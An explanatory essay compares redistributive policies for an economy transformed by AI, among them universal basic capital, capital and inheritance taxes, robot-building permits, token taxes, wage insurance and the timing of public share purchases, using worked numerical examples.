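Policies that work while AI is a tool may stop working once it can do every job. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the main proposals under three assumptions about whether AI stays a tool for people, takes over some essential tasks completely, or takes over all of them.

In their model, production needs physical capital, including computer chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI software can do. As long as some essential thinking still needs people, thinking remains scarce and wages keep a stable share of income in the long run. Once software can do all the thinking, firms can copy the software onto every chip they have, so hardware becomes the scarce input and its owners receive nearly all income.

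Suppose the average income is 1, everyone earns the same wage, and capital earns 40 percent of income while AI is a tool. A person who owns no capital then earns 0.6. If the government gives everyone equal shares in 30 percent of all capital, her income rises to 0.72. Under full automation, capital earns all income, so she would have nothing without the policy and 0.3 with it. A 30 percent tax on capital income, paid out equally, would give her the same amounts.

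Growiec and colleagues prefer universal basic capital because it changes who owns the wealth. Under the tax, a few families still own it, and they have reason to hide income, move it abroad or lobby for smaller payments. Growiec and colleagues find that selling permits to build robots and chips and sharing out the proceeds works much like the tax but is harder to evade, since firms have to pay before they build. Taxes on land, energy or consumption reduce inequality less. A consumption tax does not discourage saving, but it would miss whatever an AI-run economy used for anything other than human consumption.

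Growiec and colleagues rate a "token tax" on the use of AI software lowest. It would help in the short run, but in the long run software earns almost nothing in their model, so the tax raises almost nothing. That result depends on competition, yet they expect a handful of companies to dominate AI. A company with the only good model could keep charging high prices, which a government could tax.

They also conclude that people should not be able to sell or accumulate these public stakes, because ownership would otherwise concentrate again. The argument is persuasive for a household without wages, which would have to sell in its first bad year. The drawback is that a person who needed $20,000 for an operation could not sell a $20,000 stake that was supposedly hers.

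Growiec and colleagues expect universal basic capital to keep up with the economy automatically, but that happens only if the public fund reinvests as large a share of its returns as other owners do. Suppose total capital grows by 10 percent a year, and the fund earns 12.5 percent and pays out 4 percent of its value. The fund then grows by 8.5 percent a year, and the public's share of all capital halves in about 50 years. To keep its share, the fund could pay out only 2.5 percent. A government under pressure from voters without wages would find it hard to keep payouts that low.

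In countries without leading AI companies, foreigners may own the machines, which would leave a national fund with less domestic capital to share. A poorer country may also have little money to buy shares abroad.

### Taxing large fortunes and inheritances

Trammell and Patel want governments to tax capital heavily, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They think only redistributing capital itself can keep both wealth and power widely spread, because if governments redistribute only income, a few people will still own the machines.

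They would tax large inheritances most and subsidize small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. They argue that such a tax does less harm to saving. A 2007 study by Kopczuk and Lupton found that about half of what people leave behind is money they had meant to spend but did not live long enough to use. Taxing that half would not have changed how much they saved. A simpler step, which Dynan and colleagues mention and the law professor Zachary Liscow supports, is to end an American rule that wipes out the tax on gains at death. If a founder dies with shares that cost almost nothing and are now worth $1 billion, the heirs owe no income tax on the gain. Without the rule, the tax would be about $238 million at the top capital gains rate of 23.8 percent.

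Trammell and Patel also suggest a required minimum level of spending, like the one American law sets for charitable foundations. If the economy's capital grows by 10 percent a year and a family earns 12.5 percent, the family has to spend at least 2.5 percent of its fortune a year to keep its share of the capital from growing. They admit that this amounts to a 100 percent tax on saving above a limit, and that some families would "spend" on things close to investment, such as research. A family could also spend on political campaigns, which would increase its power. They add that people with little capital might need a maximum level of spending, so that they don't use up the assets they need to live on.

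The main objection is that these taxes slow growth, and Trammell and Patel agree that the harm would be greater under full automation than it is today. Growth now depends largely on new technology, but under full automation it would depend on how much owners reinvest. In the earlier example, owners earn 12.5 percent and reinvest 80 percent of it, so capital grows by 10 percent a year. A 20 percent tax on their income, paid to people who spend it all, reduces growth to 8 percent. After 50 years the economy has 47 times its original capital, compared with 117 times without the tax. People who own nothing would still be far better off with the tax, because they would receive a fifth of owners' income instead of nothing. Albrecht's warning that workers would pay for a capital tax through lower wages applies mainly before full automation, while people still have wages to lose.

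Capital could also move abroad. If an investor holds equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, the investor can put all new investment in the other. At a return of 5 percent, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about eight years, and at 12.5 percent after about three and a half. Chips that wear out quickly make the move faster. Automated factories could also go almost anywhere, because they would not need skilled workers nearby.

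Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to agree on a common tax. Small tax havens are easy to punish today because a country with few people can produce only so much. If machines did the work, a haven that attracted enough of them could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Growiec and colleagues describe a partial solution from Mark Garman, an emeritus professor at Berkeley. Each company's contribution to a public fund would depend on its sales in the country, so moving its factories would not reduce what it owed. This would work for countries with many customers, but AI-run companies that sold mostly to each other could still avoid it.

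Land cannot move, and taxing it does not reduce its supply. But a tax on natural resources cannot raise more than the resources earn, which Trammell and Patel put at about 5 percent of world income. Social Security alone costs slightly more than that as a share of the American economy.

### What has to come before wages fall

Buying shares is the most urgent measure, because their price will rise as soon as investors expect AI to earn large profits. Suppose the US government buys $100 billion of shares a year for ten years, and prices then triple. Its shares are now worth $3 trillion, or about $8,800 per American. If it waits until prices have tripled, the same money buys a third as many shares. Sachs and Kotlikoff's transfer from old to young also takes time, because it works by building up a public stock of machines through at least one round of taxing and investing.

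Buying early is risky, especially with borrowed money. If stock prices halved, a government that had borrowed $1 trillion to buy stock would lose $500 billion and still owe the full $1 trillion. Dynan and colleagues think the risk is acceptable if the purchases stay small, and that expanding a small fund later would be easier than creating a new one. They also suggest automatic triggers, such as buying stock once capital's share of income passes a set level. That seems a poor way to buy stock, since prices would already have risen by the time official statistics showed the change.

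Triggers work much better for supporting displaced workers. The United States used to offer wage insurance to workers over 50 who lost their jobs to foreign trade. For up to two years, it paid half the difference between a person's old and new wages, up to a total of $10,000. Someone whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 would have reached that limit after one year. Congress let the program lapse in 2022. Wage insurance would help people keep saving for retirement during a slow transition, but only while there were new jobs for them to take. Compulsory saving from wages also has to start early, since it raises nothing once wages are gone.

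Agreements between countries on taxing capital would also need to come first, before any tax haven grew too large to pressure. Inheritance taxes can wait a little longer, but they would have to cover gifts and trusts from the start, because wealthy families could move their money into them as soon as they saw the tax coming.

Governments could change how they pay for pensions fairly late, because they already collect taxes on profits and investment income and could use them for pensions within a year or two. Cash payments can also start quickly. But the changes would be politically harder by then, because owners would have more influence and people without wages would have less. Dynan and colleagues warn that waiting for clear evidence could rule out some policies.

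Elmendorf, who ran the Congressional Budget Office from 2009 to 2015, told The Center Square in July 2026 that he saw no sign of Congress dealing with how AI would affect taxes and spending. The Trump Accounts are the main U.S. step toward giving everyone some capital, and the first children to receive the $1,000 will turn 18 in 2043.
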